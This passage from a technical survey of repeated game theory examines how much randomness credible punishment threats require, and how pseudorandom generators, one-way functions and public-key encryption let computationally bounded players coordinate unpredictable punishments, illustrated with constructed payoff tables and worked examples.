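Hubáček and colleagues prove that the same method works whenever each player has some stage-game equilibrium that gives that player more than the punishment level. The players follow a fixed schedule of unrandomized actions until the last m rounds. They then cycle through these stage-game equilibria, unless someone deviated earlier, in which case that player gets the punishment level instead. m must be large enough for this loss to outweigh the most a player could gain in a single round by deviating. It depends on the stage game but not on n, so the amount of randomness the players use in equilibrium does not grow with the length of the game. In the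 example, m = 1 is enough.

The example relies on an empty threat. Heads gives a higher payoff than "punish" whatever the other player does, so neither player would want to punish in the last round. Since the stage game has only one equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the n-round game is to flip a coin in every round. The players would then need n random bits each, as in matching pennies, and would average 0 instead of nearly 3. Subgame-perfect equilibria with little randomness exist if the stage game has two equilibria with different payoffs for each player, because the players can punish a deviation by switching to the equilibrium that is worse for the deviator.

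The theorem covers only the randomness that the players use while everyone follows the schedule. In the example, punishing also takes no random bits, because "punish" is a fixed action. But if the only effective punishment were to play matching pennies well, the punisher would have to stay unpredictable for the rest of the game.

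## Threats that need an unpredictable punisher

A fixed punishment can only deter players whose cooperative payoff is above their pure punishment level. No punishment can deter a player whose cooperative payoff is below the mixed punishment level. When the payoff is between the two levels, the punisher has to be unpredictable, so a shortage of random bits can prevent two players from cooperating. One-way functions may help them.

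### A game without an effective fixed punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma the two punishment levels are equal, so there is nothing between them. The following game is a new example, constructed here so that cooperation pays an amount between the two:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: heads | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
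| Player 1: tails | 5, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

If neither player cooperates, they are playing a form of matching pennies in which the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose Player 2 punishes Player 1 by always playing heads. Player 1 can then play heads too and get 4, more than the 3 from cooperating. Always playing tails would punish Player 1 no more effectively, and if Player 2 cooperated, Player 1 could get 5. The pure punishment level is therefore 4. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to an average of 2, the mixed level, by flipping a fair coin in every round to choose heads or tails. The pure and mixed levels for Player 2 are also 4 and 2.

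Let both players cooperate until somebody deviates and then flip coins forever. This threat is credible, because a pair of fair coin flips is the only equilibrium of the stage game. A deviator gets 5 once. If they can then guess the punisher's move with probability q, they get 4q in each later round. Deviating does not pay if

5(1 − d) + 4qd ≤ 3, which means d ≥ 2/(5 − 4q).

| Chance of guessing the punisher's move | Deviator's payoff per round of punishment | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
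|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 or more | 3 or more | none below 1 |

### How many random bits the threat takes

Suppose the deviator has unlimited computing power and the punishment is long. If the punisher has an average of h random bits per round, the majority strategy wins at least 1 − h per round in ordinary matching pennies. In this game, breaking even pays 2 and winning every round pays 4, so the same strategy pays at least

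2 + 2(1 − h) = 4 − 2h.

This is more than 3 if h is below 1/2, so a punisher with fewer than half the random bits needed to flip a coin every round cannot deter a very patient deviator.

With discounting, the punisher should use the random bits first, because early rounds count most. If there are B bits and the punisher's moves are predictable once they run out, deviating does not pay as long as

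2dᴮ⁺¹ ≤ 3d − 2.

This takes 9 bits at d = 0.9, 71 bits at d = 0.99 and 6,934 bits at d = 0.9999. For patient players, the number of bits is about 0.69/(1 − d), which is also the number of rounds it takes for a payoff's weight to halve. The punisher only has to be unpredictable for that long.

When players have very few random bits, less cooperative equilibria are also impossible. Over n rounds, each player can get an average of at least 4 minus twice the other player's random bits per round, by playing heads or tails, whichever is the better reply. If both have almost no random bits, each could therefore get nearly 4. But the two players' payoffs in the stage game never total more than 6, so at least one of them averages no more than 3 and could gain nearly 1 per round by switching to the better replies.

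### What little randomness can enforce

Arthaud (2023), in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*, proves that punishers with little randomness face a similar limit in every finitely repeated game. Let v be a player's pure punishment level, and suppose that nobody uses more than f(n) bits of entropy during an n-round punishment. For any small ε, the punished player can then average at least

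v − O(f(n)/(εn)) − O(ε),

where O(·) stands for at most a constant times the expression in brackets.

The proof divides the rounds according to how much entropy the punishers use. At most f(n)/ε rounds can use more than ε bits each. With 1,000 bits for 100,000 rounds, for example, at most 10,000 rounds can use more than 0.1 bits. In the other rounds the punishers' moves are nearly certain (a coin with 0.1 bits of entropy lands on the same side almost 99 percent of the time), so the best reply earns almost as much as it would against a fixed punishment. If f(n) is a vanishing fraction of n, setting ε to the square root of f(n)/n makes both the share of high-entropy rounds and the shortfall in the other rounds vanish.

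An equilibrium with so little randomness must therefore give every player at least the pure punishment level in the long run. This is half of Arthaud's characterization for two players. The n-round game has equilibria whose entropy stays below a fixed bound, however large n is, if and only if the stage game has an equilibrium in pure strategies or meets both of these conditions:

- Some coordinated mixture of the stage game's outcomes gives each player at least the pure punishment level.
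- Some equilibrium of the stage game gives at least one player more than the mixed punishment level.

The second condition is needed because the game has a known last round. If every stage-game equilibrium requires randomness, players with few random bits must often play something other than an equilibrium, and at least one of them could then gain immediately by deviating. Only the prospect of a later loss can deter this, so at least one player must have something to lose in the closing rounds. Hubáček and colleagues had assumed that every player does. In a two-player game, one such player is enough, because the threat of losing good payoffs at the end can induce that player to reward the other in earlier rounds.

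The game with cooperation, heads and tails meets neither condition. No mixture of outcomes gives both players 4, and the only stage-game equilibrium gives each player 2. If the players know that the game ends after round n, an exact equilibrium therefore requires n random bits from each player and gives each only 2 per round. The cooperative equilibrium exists only if the game has no known end or the players ignore small gains.

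The entropy an equilibrium requires is either bounded or linear in n, which Arthaud calls a 0–1 law. The conditions are necessary whenever the entropy is a vanishing fraction of n, and the same conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium with bounded entropy. So if √n bits are enough, a fixed number is enough too. The law also holds with more than two players, although the characterization is more complicated. It applies to random bits as well as entropy, because the expected number of coin flips a player needs exceeds the strategy's entropy by less than two.

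If one-way functions exist, this law does not apply to polynomial-time players. They can reach a computational equilibrium in matching pennies with √n random bits each, although no fixed number of bits would be enough.

### Randomness that the players never use

The amount of randomness an equilibrium needs depends on whether the count includes punishments that never happen. Arthaud distinguishes total entropy, the most randomness a player's strategy could use after any sequence of moves, from effective entropy, which counts only sequences that can occur when everyone follows the equilibrium. In the infinite game where players can choose cooperation, heads or tails, the effective entropy is zero because both players always cooperate, but the total entropy is infinite if their threatened punishment is to flip coins forever.

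Hubáček and colleagues showed that many finitely repeated games have equilibria with bounded effective entropy. Effective entropy is the right measure for players who can get random bits when they need them but prefer not to use them. Arthaud points out that it does not describe players who cannot produce enough bits to carry out the punishment. The characterization above uses total entropy.

Adding a fourth action, "settle", to the example shows how much this matters. If both players settle, each gets 4. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. The punishment levels are still 4 and 2, but both settling is now a stage-game equilibrium.

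With little total entropy, the players' average payoffs can only approach 4 each, because no other feasible payoffs give both players at least 4. If the players can punish with coin flips, they can also enforce unequal payoffs. For example, they can repeat a five-round cycle in which both settle three times and then Player 2 cooperates twice while Player 1 plays heads. Over each cycle, Player 1 averages 4.4 and Player 2 averages 2.4. Both settle in the last four rounds of the game.

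If Player 2 deviates, Player 1 chooses every remaining move by flipping a coin. The best time for Player 2 to deviate is at the start of the two unfavourable rounds in the final cycle. By playing tails against heads, Player 2 gets 4 in the first round and an average of 2 in the second, instead of 0 in both. But the punishment reduces Player 2's payoff by 2 in each of the last four rounds, so deviating gains 6 points and loses 8. The players never use random bits in this equilibrium, but Player 1 must be able to produce almost n of them.

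### What a pseudorandom generator adds

If one-way functions exist and deviators have only polynomial time, punishers need far fewer random bits. In the game with the fourth action, Player 1 can keep a secret seed of nᵃ bits, for some a between 0 and 1, and use a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a punishment if Player 2 deviates. A polynomial-time deviator gains only a negligible amount by predicting the generator, so Player 2 still loses about 2 points overall. In the resulting computational equilibrium, the players average 4.4 and 2.4, although their total entropy is a vanishing fraction of n.

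Hardness therefore widens the set of payoffs that players with short seeds can enforce. Without it, a punisher must use nearly fixed punishments, and cooperation must give players at least the pure level. With a generator, this minimum falls to the mixed level, as it does for players with unlimited random bits. The wider set need not benefit everyone. In this example, Player 2 gets 2.4 instead of 4 because Player 1 can make a stronger threat.

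In the infinite game without the fourth action, generators make cooperation possible. Let d = 1 − 1/n, so that the players become more patient as n grows and the threat requires about 0.69n truly random bits. (If d were fixed, the threat would require a fixed number of bits, and even a seed of nᵃ bits would be long enough for large n.) Each player keeps a seed of nᵃ bits, which a generator can stretch into n² moves. Later rounds have a combined weight of about e⁻ⁿ.

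By Budinich and Fortnow's argument for matching pennies, a fast deviator cannot guess noticeably more than half of the moves. A player who deviates in the first round therefore gets a total of at most about

5/n + 2(1 − 1/n) = 2 + 3/n,

compared with 3 for cooperating. Deviating later is no better, because the cooperative moves before it reveal nothing about the seed.

Since the deviator loses almost a full point, the players do not have to ignore negligible gains, as they must in matching pennies. A deviator could try to guess the seed, but the expected gain is far too small to make up for the lost cooperation. At d = 0.9999, for example, each player could keep a 128-bit seed for a modern cipher instead of 6,934 random bits. A deviator with unlimited time could still find the seed by trying every possibility, and would then get 4 in every later round.

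### If one-way functions do not exist

Threats may still work without one-way functions, even though their absence rules out a computational equilibrium in matching pennies for players with short seeds. The best known general method gives a fast player a gain of only about 1/n per round in matching pennies. Against the punisher in the example, this would raise the deviator's average payoff from 2 to 2 + c/n for some constant c. A patient deviator needs an average above 3 to benefit from deviating, so it must guess right more than three quarters of the time over a large part of the punishment.

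This is possible if the punisher's moves do not depend on the deviator's. The deviator can then repeatedly sample seeds that fit the moves so far, as in matching pennies. A result in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) implies that the deviator does not need to know the punisher's program. (Pessiland is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which some NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist.) The paper is about machine learning and does not discuss games, so applying its result to punishment is an inference.

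The method approximates an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the moves so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. If the punisher's program and seed take up L bits in total, the predictor gives this combination an initial weight of at least about 2⁻ᴸ. The sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it assigns to the punisher's actual moves is therefore at most about L, however long the punishment lasts. With L = 1,000 and a million rounds, this is at most about a thousandth of a bit per round, so the predictor is right more than 99.9 percent of the time on average.

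The ideal predictor would be far too slow to use, but if almost one-way functions don't exist, a fast algorithm can approximate it. For a seed of s bits, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner needs a number of rounds proportional to s/(ε²δ) to predict to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Naor and Rothblum's method needs on the order of s/(ε⁴δ²). With ε = δ = 0.1, Hirahara and Nanashima's bound is smaller by a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants. The deviator then predicts correctly at least 81 percent of the time and gets about 3.24 per round, so deviating is worthwhile for a patient player.

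Hirahara and Nanashima showed that a learner can pick the round in which it makes a prediction at random, because their learner's predictions are accurate in all but a small fraction of rounds. This refuted Naor and Rothblum's claim that a learner must use its knowledge of the process to decide when to predict. The result matters for deterrence because a deviator has to keep guessing correctly, whereas one good prediction is enough to break an equilibrium in matching pennies.

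Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024) found a related connection in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* by studying gamblers who bet on the bits of an infinite sequence. The odds depend on a number s. They are fair at s = 1, while at s = 1/2 a gambler loses 29 percent of their money per bet, averaged over the two possible outcomes. The lowest s at which a fast gambler can still get arbitrarily rich measures how much information the sequence appears to contain per bit. If one-way functions exist, some fast process with a short seed produces sequences that appear to contain far more information than they do. Conversely, if a fast process with a short seed produces such sequences, then almost one-way functions exist.

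The critical value for deterrence is again one half. A gambler who can get rich at some s can convert the same bets into guesses that are right in about 1 − s/2 of the rounds, at least at infinitely many points in the sequence. If s is below 1/2, the guesses are right more than three quarters of the time at those points.

All of these methods assume that one-way functions don't exist, but a punisher with a badly designed generator may be predictable even if they do. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* says it is still unclear whether universal extrapolation can help learn such simpler sources without that assumption.

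None of these results covers a punisher who reacts to the deviator's moves. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner needs more time than the process it predicts, and if the punisher reacts, that process includes the learner itself. Menuhin and Naor described a similar obstacle in matching pennies.

If P equalled NP, a fast deviator could get around this problem by sampling almost uniformly from the seeds that fit the history, however that history came about. The deviator could then approximate the majority strategy even against a punisher who reacts. The uncertainty therefore remains only in worlds, such as Pessiland, where P differs from NP but one-way functions do not exist. There, a punisher with a short seed might still be able to deter fast deviators by reacting to their moves.

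## Secretly coordinated punishment in larger groups

Two players who punish a third may have to coordinate their moves without letting the third predict them. The following game, constructed for this report, takes the earlier example in which A and B try to punish C and adds an option to share. In every round, each of the three players shares, shows heads, or shows tails.

| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
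| All three share | 1 each | 0.6 |
| Anything else | −1 for showing a side, 0 for sharing | 0 if A and B show the same side and C doesn't show it, 1 otherwise |

In a single round, C would show heads or tails and get a payoff of 1, because A and B have no reason to accept the lower payoff that comes with showing a side. C will accept 0.6 in every round only if refusing leads to a worse outcome.

As in the earlier example, A and B can hold C to 1 with definite moves, to 3/4 with separate coins and to 1/2 with one coin flipped in secret. Separate coins cannot do better than 3/4. Suppose A shows heads with probability a and B with probability b. Then both show heads with probability ab and both show tails with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, because a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) are each at most 1/4, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. C can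 show the side that A and B are less likely to agree on, and so gets at least 3/4.

If punishment starts at once and gives C an average of p per round, C gets a total of (1 − d) + dp by refusing to share. With p = 1/2, this total is at most 0.6 when d is at least 0.8, but with p = 3/4 it is more than 0.6 however patient C is. A and B therefore need a shared secret to make C accept 0.6, or any other payoff between 1/2 and 3/4.

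In *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, Bavly and Peretz (2019) study the coin game without the option to share, and with all of C's payoffs lowered by 1. They explain why A and B cannot create the secret during play if C remembers the whole history and can compute anything. A and B each choose their next move based on the history and their own private coin flips. C may learn something about each player's flips from the history, but the history never correlates A's flips with B's, so their next moves are always independent from C's point of view.

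If memory is limited, A and B can sometimes coordinate without cryptography. If each remembers the last k rounds, they can play a repeating cycle of 2k rounds in which their joint moves look like flips of a shared coin. An observer who remembers only their last m moves can't predict the next one as long as m is less than 2k, even if m is greater than k. C can do better than this observer by recording information about earlier rounds in its own moves. Even so, Bavly and Peretz prove that the correlation between A and B, measured in bits per round, is at most proportional to k/m. A and B can therefore barely coordinate against a player whose memory is far longer than theirs.

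### Working out how to punish

A group of punishers may also be unable to calculate the best punishment. Borgs and colleagues proved that the punishment level is NP-hard to compute when there are three players and the punishers randomize independently. They did this by turning a colouring problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether a network of N nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour.

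In the game, A and B each name a node and a colour. C picks one of these two players and guesses which node that player named. C gets 1 if the guess is correct, if A and B give the same node different colours, or if they give two connected nodes the same colour. Otherwise C gets 0.

If the network has a valid colouring, A and B can each name a random node and its colour in that colouring. They then never contradict each other, and C guesses right with probability 1/N. If there is no valid colouring and N is at least 4, C can get at least 1/N + 1/(3N²). If A or B names some node with a higher probability than that, C guesses that node. Otherwise, A and B both spread their choices almost evenly, so C guesses at random, and A and B contradict each other with probability at least 4/(9N²). For a network of ten nodes, C's punishment level is therefore 0.1 if a valid colouring exists and at least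 0.103 if not. Anyone who could compute the level this precisely could solve the colouring problem.

The difficulty disappears if A and B share a secret source of randomness. They can both name the same random node and always call it red. They never contradict each other, so C's punishment level is 1/N whether or not the network has a valid colouring. In general, the correlated punishment level is the solution of a linear program, which a computer can find in polynomial time.

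The players could avoid calculating a punishment by playing an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, but finding one is PPAD-hard even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Borgs and colleagues' main result is that repetition does not make finding an equilibrium easier with three or more players, although it does with two.

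The proof adds a third player, called the kibitzer, to an ordinary two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the two players and an action. The named player pays the kibitzer however much more that action would have earned in the original game than the one they took, or collects the difference if it would have earned less. These are the only payments. In matching pennies, for example, if Player 1 shows heads 60 percent of the time and Player 2 flips a fair coin, the kibitzer can name Player 2 and tails and earn 0.2 per round on average.

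The new game is zero-sum and each of the three players can guarantee at least 0, so in equilibrium each gets exactly 0. If the first two players departed from an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could profit in that round and guarantee at least 0 in later rounds. A fast algorithm for finding equilibria of the repeated three-player game would therefore also find equilibria of the one-shot two-player game. The argument extends to discounted games and to ε-equilibria with inverse-polynomial ε. It also implies that no fast, general-purpose learning rule is always a best reply to itself in such games.

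### Exchanging a seed through the moves

Halpern and colleagues accept this proof but change two of its assumptions. Borgs and colleagues allow a deviator unlimited computing power and let players remember only the public history. Halpern and colleagues require deviations to run in polynomial time and let players keep a private memory, which can include earlier coin flips. Both changes are necessary. Without private memory, B could not keep a secret key, and with unlimited time, C could search for the secret key that fits B's public key.

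With these changes, and assuming secure public-key encryption exists, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game for any fixed number of players and any inverse polynomial ε.

The algorithm begins with a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. In such an equilibrium, a trusted mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player only their own action, and no player can gain by disobeying. Linear programming finds such equilibria quickly, and they give every player at least the correlated punishment level. In the repeated game, the players can get these payoffs without a mediator by going through the combinations in a fixed order and playing each as often as its probability requires.

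In the first phase of the strategy, everyone follows this fixed sequence. In the game with A, B and C, they can share in every round.

The second phase begins when a player deviates. The players have no separate channel, so they communicate through their moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the others for 1. If C deviates, B generates a pair of keys and broadcasts the public one, one bit per round. A then picks a random seed, encrypts it with B's public key and broadcasts the result the same way. C sees every bit but cannot read the seed. In a larger group, every punisher broadcasts a public key, and one of them sends the seed to each of the others.

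In the third phase, A and B use the seed s to select a pseudorandom function fₛ. In round t, both compute fₛ(t) and show heads if its first bit is 0 and tails if it is 1. C can do no better than guess, and gets about 1/2 on average. In other games, the punishers use fₛ(t) to draw a combination of actions from the correlated punishment, and each plays their own action from it. The punishment continues forever.

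The same method works against the kibitzer. The other two players can punish with any correlated equilibrium of the original game, because without seeing the draw, the kibitzer cannot name an action that would have been better on average.

### Why the deviator cannot predict the punishment

To show that C can gain only a negligible amount in the third phase, Halpern and colleagues compare the real punishment with two imaginary versions. In the first, A broadcasts an encryption of 0 instead of the seed, and B gets the seed in some way that C cannot observe. In the second, A and B also replace the pseudorandom function with a truly random one that only they know. There, C cannot get more than the correlated punishment level, apart from a negligible rounding error. (Fair coin flips cannot produce a probability such as 1/3 exactly.)

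If C did noticeably better in the real game than in the first imaginary version, a fast program could break the encryption. Given an encryption of either the seed or 0, the program would simulate all three players and measure C's payoff. If C did noticeably better in the first imaginary version than in the second, a similar simulation would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. C might do well in a single simulation by luck, so the program has to average over many. If stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and C's gain is μ, about n/μ² simulations make the chance of a mistake exponentially small, and this number is polynomial if μ is noticeable.

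A pseudorandom function protects A and B only if C has no information about the seed. In the real game, C has seen an encryption of the seed, so the proof has to deal with the encryption first.

### How patient the players must be

The punishment cannot start until A and B have exchanged the seed, and C may get the highest possible payoff in the meantime. RSA, a common public-key scheme, typically uses keys and encrypted messages of 2,048 bits, so with one bit per round the exchange takes 4,096 rounds. A C who stops sharing could get 1 in that round and in each round of the exchange, followed by 1/2 per round, for a total of

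1 − ½d⁴⁰⁹⁷.

This is no more than 0.6 if d is at least 0.999946, compared with 0.8 when A and B already share a secret. If d is the probability of another round, the game must last more than 18,000 rounds on average.

The players must not be too patient either. In Halpern and colleagues' model, the time available for choosing a move is polynomial in n and the number of rounds so far, so after exponentially many rounds C would have time to break the encryption. This does no harm if discounting has made the payoffs from those rounds negligible. The theorem therefore requires 1 − d to be an inverse polynomial in n, which is small enough for the exchange not to matter but large enough to discount the late rounds this heavily.

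The result is weaker than a computational equilibrium because it allows a noticeable ε. The fixed sequence only approximates the payoffs of the correlated equilibrium, so it may leave a player slightly below their punishment level. The example with A, B and C does not need this tolerance, because C gets 0.6 from sharing and would get about 1/2 during the punishment, so a sufficiently patient C loses by deviating.

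If the encryption turned out to be weak, however, C could predict every move of the punishment and get 1 per round. A and B could have held C to 3/4 by flipping separate coins instead.

Halpern and colleagues also extend the method to games with many players in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Only those neighbours then have to coordinate the punishment.

### Making the threat credible

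A and B each lose 1 in every round in which they show heads or tails. Once the punishment has begun, A could avoid this loss by sharing while B goes on punishing, so permanent punishment is an empty threat. Halpern and colleagues' second construction limits the punishment to a fixed number of rounds, after which everyone returns to the agreed sequence.

The punishment must still be long enough that C doesn't gain by deviating again each time the punishment ends. In each cycle, C may get 1 per round for 4,097 rounds, including the round in which C deviates, and then 1/2 per round during the punishment. C's average payoff is at most 0.6 if the punishment lasts at least 4 × 4,097 = 16,388 rounds.

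The punishment must also be short compared with the future that the players care about. If it lasts 20,000 rounds, A could save up to about 24,000 points by refusing to take part in it or in the exchange. At d = 0.9999996, this adds a little less than 0.01 to A's total payoff, a gain that a subgame-perfect 0.01-equilibrium allows. The construction does not penalize shirking, so the threat is credible only if the punishers ignore gains of this size. Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 folk theorem, for players with unlimited computing power, avoids the problem by rewarding the punishers afterwards.

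Encryption causes the same difficulty for subgame perfection that Gradwohl and colleagues found with one-way permutations. Once B has announced a public key, C could gain by switching to a program that has the matching secret key built in. Halpern and colleagues solve this by having the punishers generate new keys and a new seed for every punishment. Such a program then helps C during only one punishment, and each punishment is too short for that to matter much.

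Halpern and colleagues call the result a computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. After every history, and whatever the players' memories contain, no player may gain more than ε by switching to another polynomial-time program. The definition covers all memory contents because a deviating program can overwrite its own memory. If the seed is missing from a punisher's memory, the strategy is to play a fixed action until the punishment ends. The equilibrium condition must hold whatever players believe about what they cannot see, whereas sequential equilibrium, the usual standard for games with hidden information, requires only that they respond well given those beliefs.

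To check that the strategies meet this condition, one would normally calculate a deviator's best reply, but a polynomial-time player may not have one, because a slightly slower program can always do slightly better. Instead, they show that any deviating program can be converted into one that does at least as well, runs only polynomially slower, and either follows the sequence or, once it has deviated, deviates again every time the sequence resumes. They then need only calculate what C can get by repeating the cycle of deviation and punishment.

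### Earlier uses of cryptography

Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, had already proved a folk theorem in which the correlated punishment level replaces the mixed one. The players are polynomial-time Turing machines that can exchange public messages. Gossner assumes there are trapdoor functions, which are hard to invert without knowing a secret.

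A second paper by Gossner, *Sharing a long secret in a few public words* (2000), uses a strategy similar to Halpern and colleagues' but without the talking. According to Halpern and colleagues, Gossner's results cover only three-player games without discounting and do not address how hard it is to find the strategies. Without discounting, the length of the exchange does not matter, because no finite number of rounds affects a long-run average.

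Cryptography can also help two players who have no third player to hide from. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 4 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. In the equilibrium where the drivers randomize independently, they get 2.5 each on average. A mediator can raise this to 3.33 by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and telling each driver only their own move. A driver who is told to swerve has no reason to disobey, because the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. But a driver who learned that the other would also swerve would go straight, to get 5 instead of 4. To replace the mediator, the drivers would need a conversation in which each learns only their own move.

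In *Computational Complexity and Communication* (2002), Urbano and Vila presented a cryptographic protocol for such a conversation. They concluded that players with limited computing power can achieve every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs without a mediator, because profitable deviations are too complicated to compute. Teague's critical comment, *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games*, appeared in the same journal in 2008. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin had proposed another cryptographic replacement for the mediator in 2000.

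In an earlier paper, *Unmediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1998), Vila and Urbano extended the idea to undiscounted two-player games in which the players observe each other's moves imperfectly. They used commutative one-way functions, which give the same result when applied in either order. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 key exchange works on this principle. Each party applies a secret function to a public value, announces the result, and then applies the same function to the other's announcement. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot easily compute.

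### Analysing the game with ideal cryptography

Halpern and colleagues had to combine the game theory and the cryptography in a single proof. Psomas and colleagues show how to separate them. A game theorist first analyses a game with ideal tools that nobody can break, such as a sealed envelope that A can pass to B without C looking inside. They prove that if strategies form a Nash equilibrium of this ideal game, they form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces the ideal tools. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium ignores gains that players would almost never see. For an ordinary game of fixed size with bounded payoffs, it is equivalent to Nash equilibrium.

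With the envelope, analyzing A, B and C requires only the arithmetic of payoffs and discounting. In the real game, the envelope must take as many rounds as the encrypted message, because the delay affects how patient C has to be. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium also compares whole strategies before play begins, so it does not establish that A and B would carry out their threat.

The theorem covers cryptography that relies on computational hardness or on trusted equipment. It does not cover protocols that are secure only if most participants behave honestly, because an equilibrium analysis cannot assume the behavior it is meant to predict. This matters for large groups of punishers because, in Halpern and colleagues' construction, every punisher knows the seed, and any one of them could make the punishment predictable by passing it to the deviator. Their equilibrium does not rule this out, because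 it covers only deviations by one player at a time.

### What the punishers must share beforehand

A and B need public-key encryption only because they start without a secret. If they already share enough random bits, they can punish even a C with unlimited computing power. Once the bits run out, they have to flip separate coins, and C's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 per round. With S shared bits, C gains nothing by deviating if

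dˢ⁺¹ ≤ 2d − 1.6,

where the exponent on the left is S + 1. This takes 96 bits at d = 0.99 and 9,167 bits at d = 0.9999.

If C has only polynomial time, A and B can use a short seed and a pseudorandom function. This requires one-way functions but not public-key encryption. They can also start punishing at once, so C does not have to be as patient. In a group where anyone might deviate, each member needs a separate seed known to everyone except that member. A group of ten would need ten seeds, and each member would hold nine.

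| What A and B share beforehand | Whom they can hold to about 1/2 | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A secret random bit for every round that matters | Any C | None |
| A short secret seed | A polynomial-time C | One-way functions |
| No secret | A polynomial-time C | Public-key encryption, in the published construction |

The assumption in the last row is sufficient, but a weaker one might do. To hold C to within a negligible amount of 1/2, however, A and B need some way of agreeing on a secret in public. Consider a round in which they succeed. If C showed heads, C would lose only if A and B both showed tails, so they must both show tails about half the time. By the same reasoning, they must both show heads about half the time. They therefore almost always show the same side, and no fast C can guess which side noticeably better than chance, so they have agreed on a secret bit while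 C watched everything they did.

Cryptographers call this key agreement. Two-message key agreement is equivalent to public-key encryption, but a longer exchange might be possible under a weaker assumption. Nobody knows how to build key agreement from an arbitrary one-way function. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that no construction can do so if it uses the function only as a black box, without relying on how the function works.

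A punishment that gives C 0.59 per round would be enough to deter a very patient C. The threat would then still work if A and B showed different sides fairly often, or if C guessed right somewhat more than half the time. The argument for key agreement does not cover such imperfect coordination, so it leaves open whether one-way functions alone would be enough for this weaker threat.

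## Strategies the other side cannot learn

In the results so far, a deviator knows the punishers' algorithm and lacks only their random bits. In practice, players may not know each other's programs at all.

Keeping the algorithm secret adds little to a punisher's unpredictability. If one-way functions exist, a secret seed is enough to make the punisher unpredictable, even when the algorithm is public. If almost one-way functions don't exist, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner can predict a punisher who ignores the history, even without access to the algorithm.

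But secrecy about the algorithm can destroy the threat. Take the earlier game in which players cooperate, show heads or show tails. Mutual cooperation pays 3, deviating against a cooperator pays 5, and a deviator averages 2 once the other player starts flipping coins. Suppose Player 1 believes that Player 2 will punish a deviation with probability r and will otherwise go on cooperating. By deviating in every round, Player 1 expects a total of

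r(5(1 − d) + 2d) + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 3rd.

This is at most 3 only if rd is at least 2/3. At d = 0.9, Player 1 must be at least about 74 percent sure of being punished. If Player 1 thinks the chance of punishment is only 50 percent, the threat fails no matter how patient Player 1 is. Player 2 should therefore announce that any deviation will trigger unpredictable play, and keep only the seed secret.

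Announcing a threat may not be enough if the punisher would rather not carry it out. The threat then works only if the punisher commits to it and the other player sees the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a player who commits first loses the whole advantage if the other player observes the choice with even slight noise. In an equilibrium without randomization, the second player already expects a particular choice and attributes any other observation to noise. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replies that this result depends on excluding randomized strategies, because Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that preserves most of the advantage when the noise is small.

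### A password in the prisoner's dilemma

*Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) studies how well a player can do knowing only what kind of opponent it faces, such as a finite automaton or a polynomial-time program.

In one example, Player 2 defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until Player 1 has played a secret sequence of n − 1 moves. Player 2 then cooperates for as long as Player 1 defects. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 goes back to defecting until the sequence is played again. An automaton with n states can play this strategy. If Player 1 knows the sequence, they can play it once, then defect and get 4 in every later round. Otherwise they have to search for it, and get at most 1 per round until they find it. Every search method misses at least one possible sequence in its first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than a billion rounds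 for an automaton with 31 states.

Neither more computing power nor a proof that P = NP would speed up the search. The automaton defects in response to every wrong sequence, so its moves reveal nothing about the secret, unlike those of a pseudorandom generator.

Fortnow and Whang also describe a polynomial-time strategy that no program can play well against. The best possible reply has an average payoff of 4, but every computable reply averages at most 2.5. Under this strategy, Player 2 divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and works through a list of all programs. For each phase, Player 2 runs one program for a limited number of steps to see whether it would have made the same move as Player 1 in a certain earlier round. If so, Player 2 defects for the entire phase.

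If Player 1 is a computer program, it is somewhere on the list, and Player 2 catches it infinitely often. Each time, Player 1 gets at most 1 per round in a phase that makes up half of the game so far, so its average payoff drops to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 or less. To avoid this, Player 1 would have to move differently from every program in the round that Player 2 checks. That requires knowing whether each program ever produces a move, which is the halting problem that no computer can solve.

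This difficulty remains even if Player 1 knows Player 2's whole program, but it depends on unlimited patience. With a fixed discount factor, a computer can find a nearly optimal reply by trying every sequence of moves up to the point where later payoffs hardly matter. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Zame and Nachbar, 1996) shows that an exactly optimal reply may still be uncomputable for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

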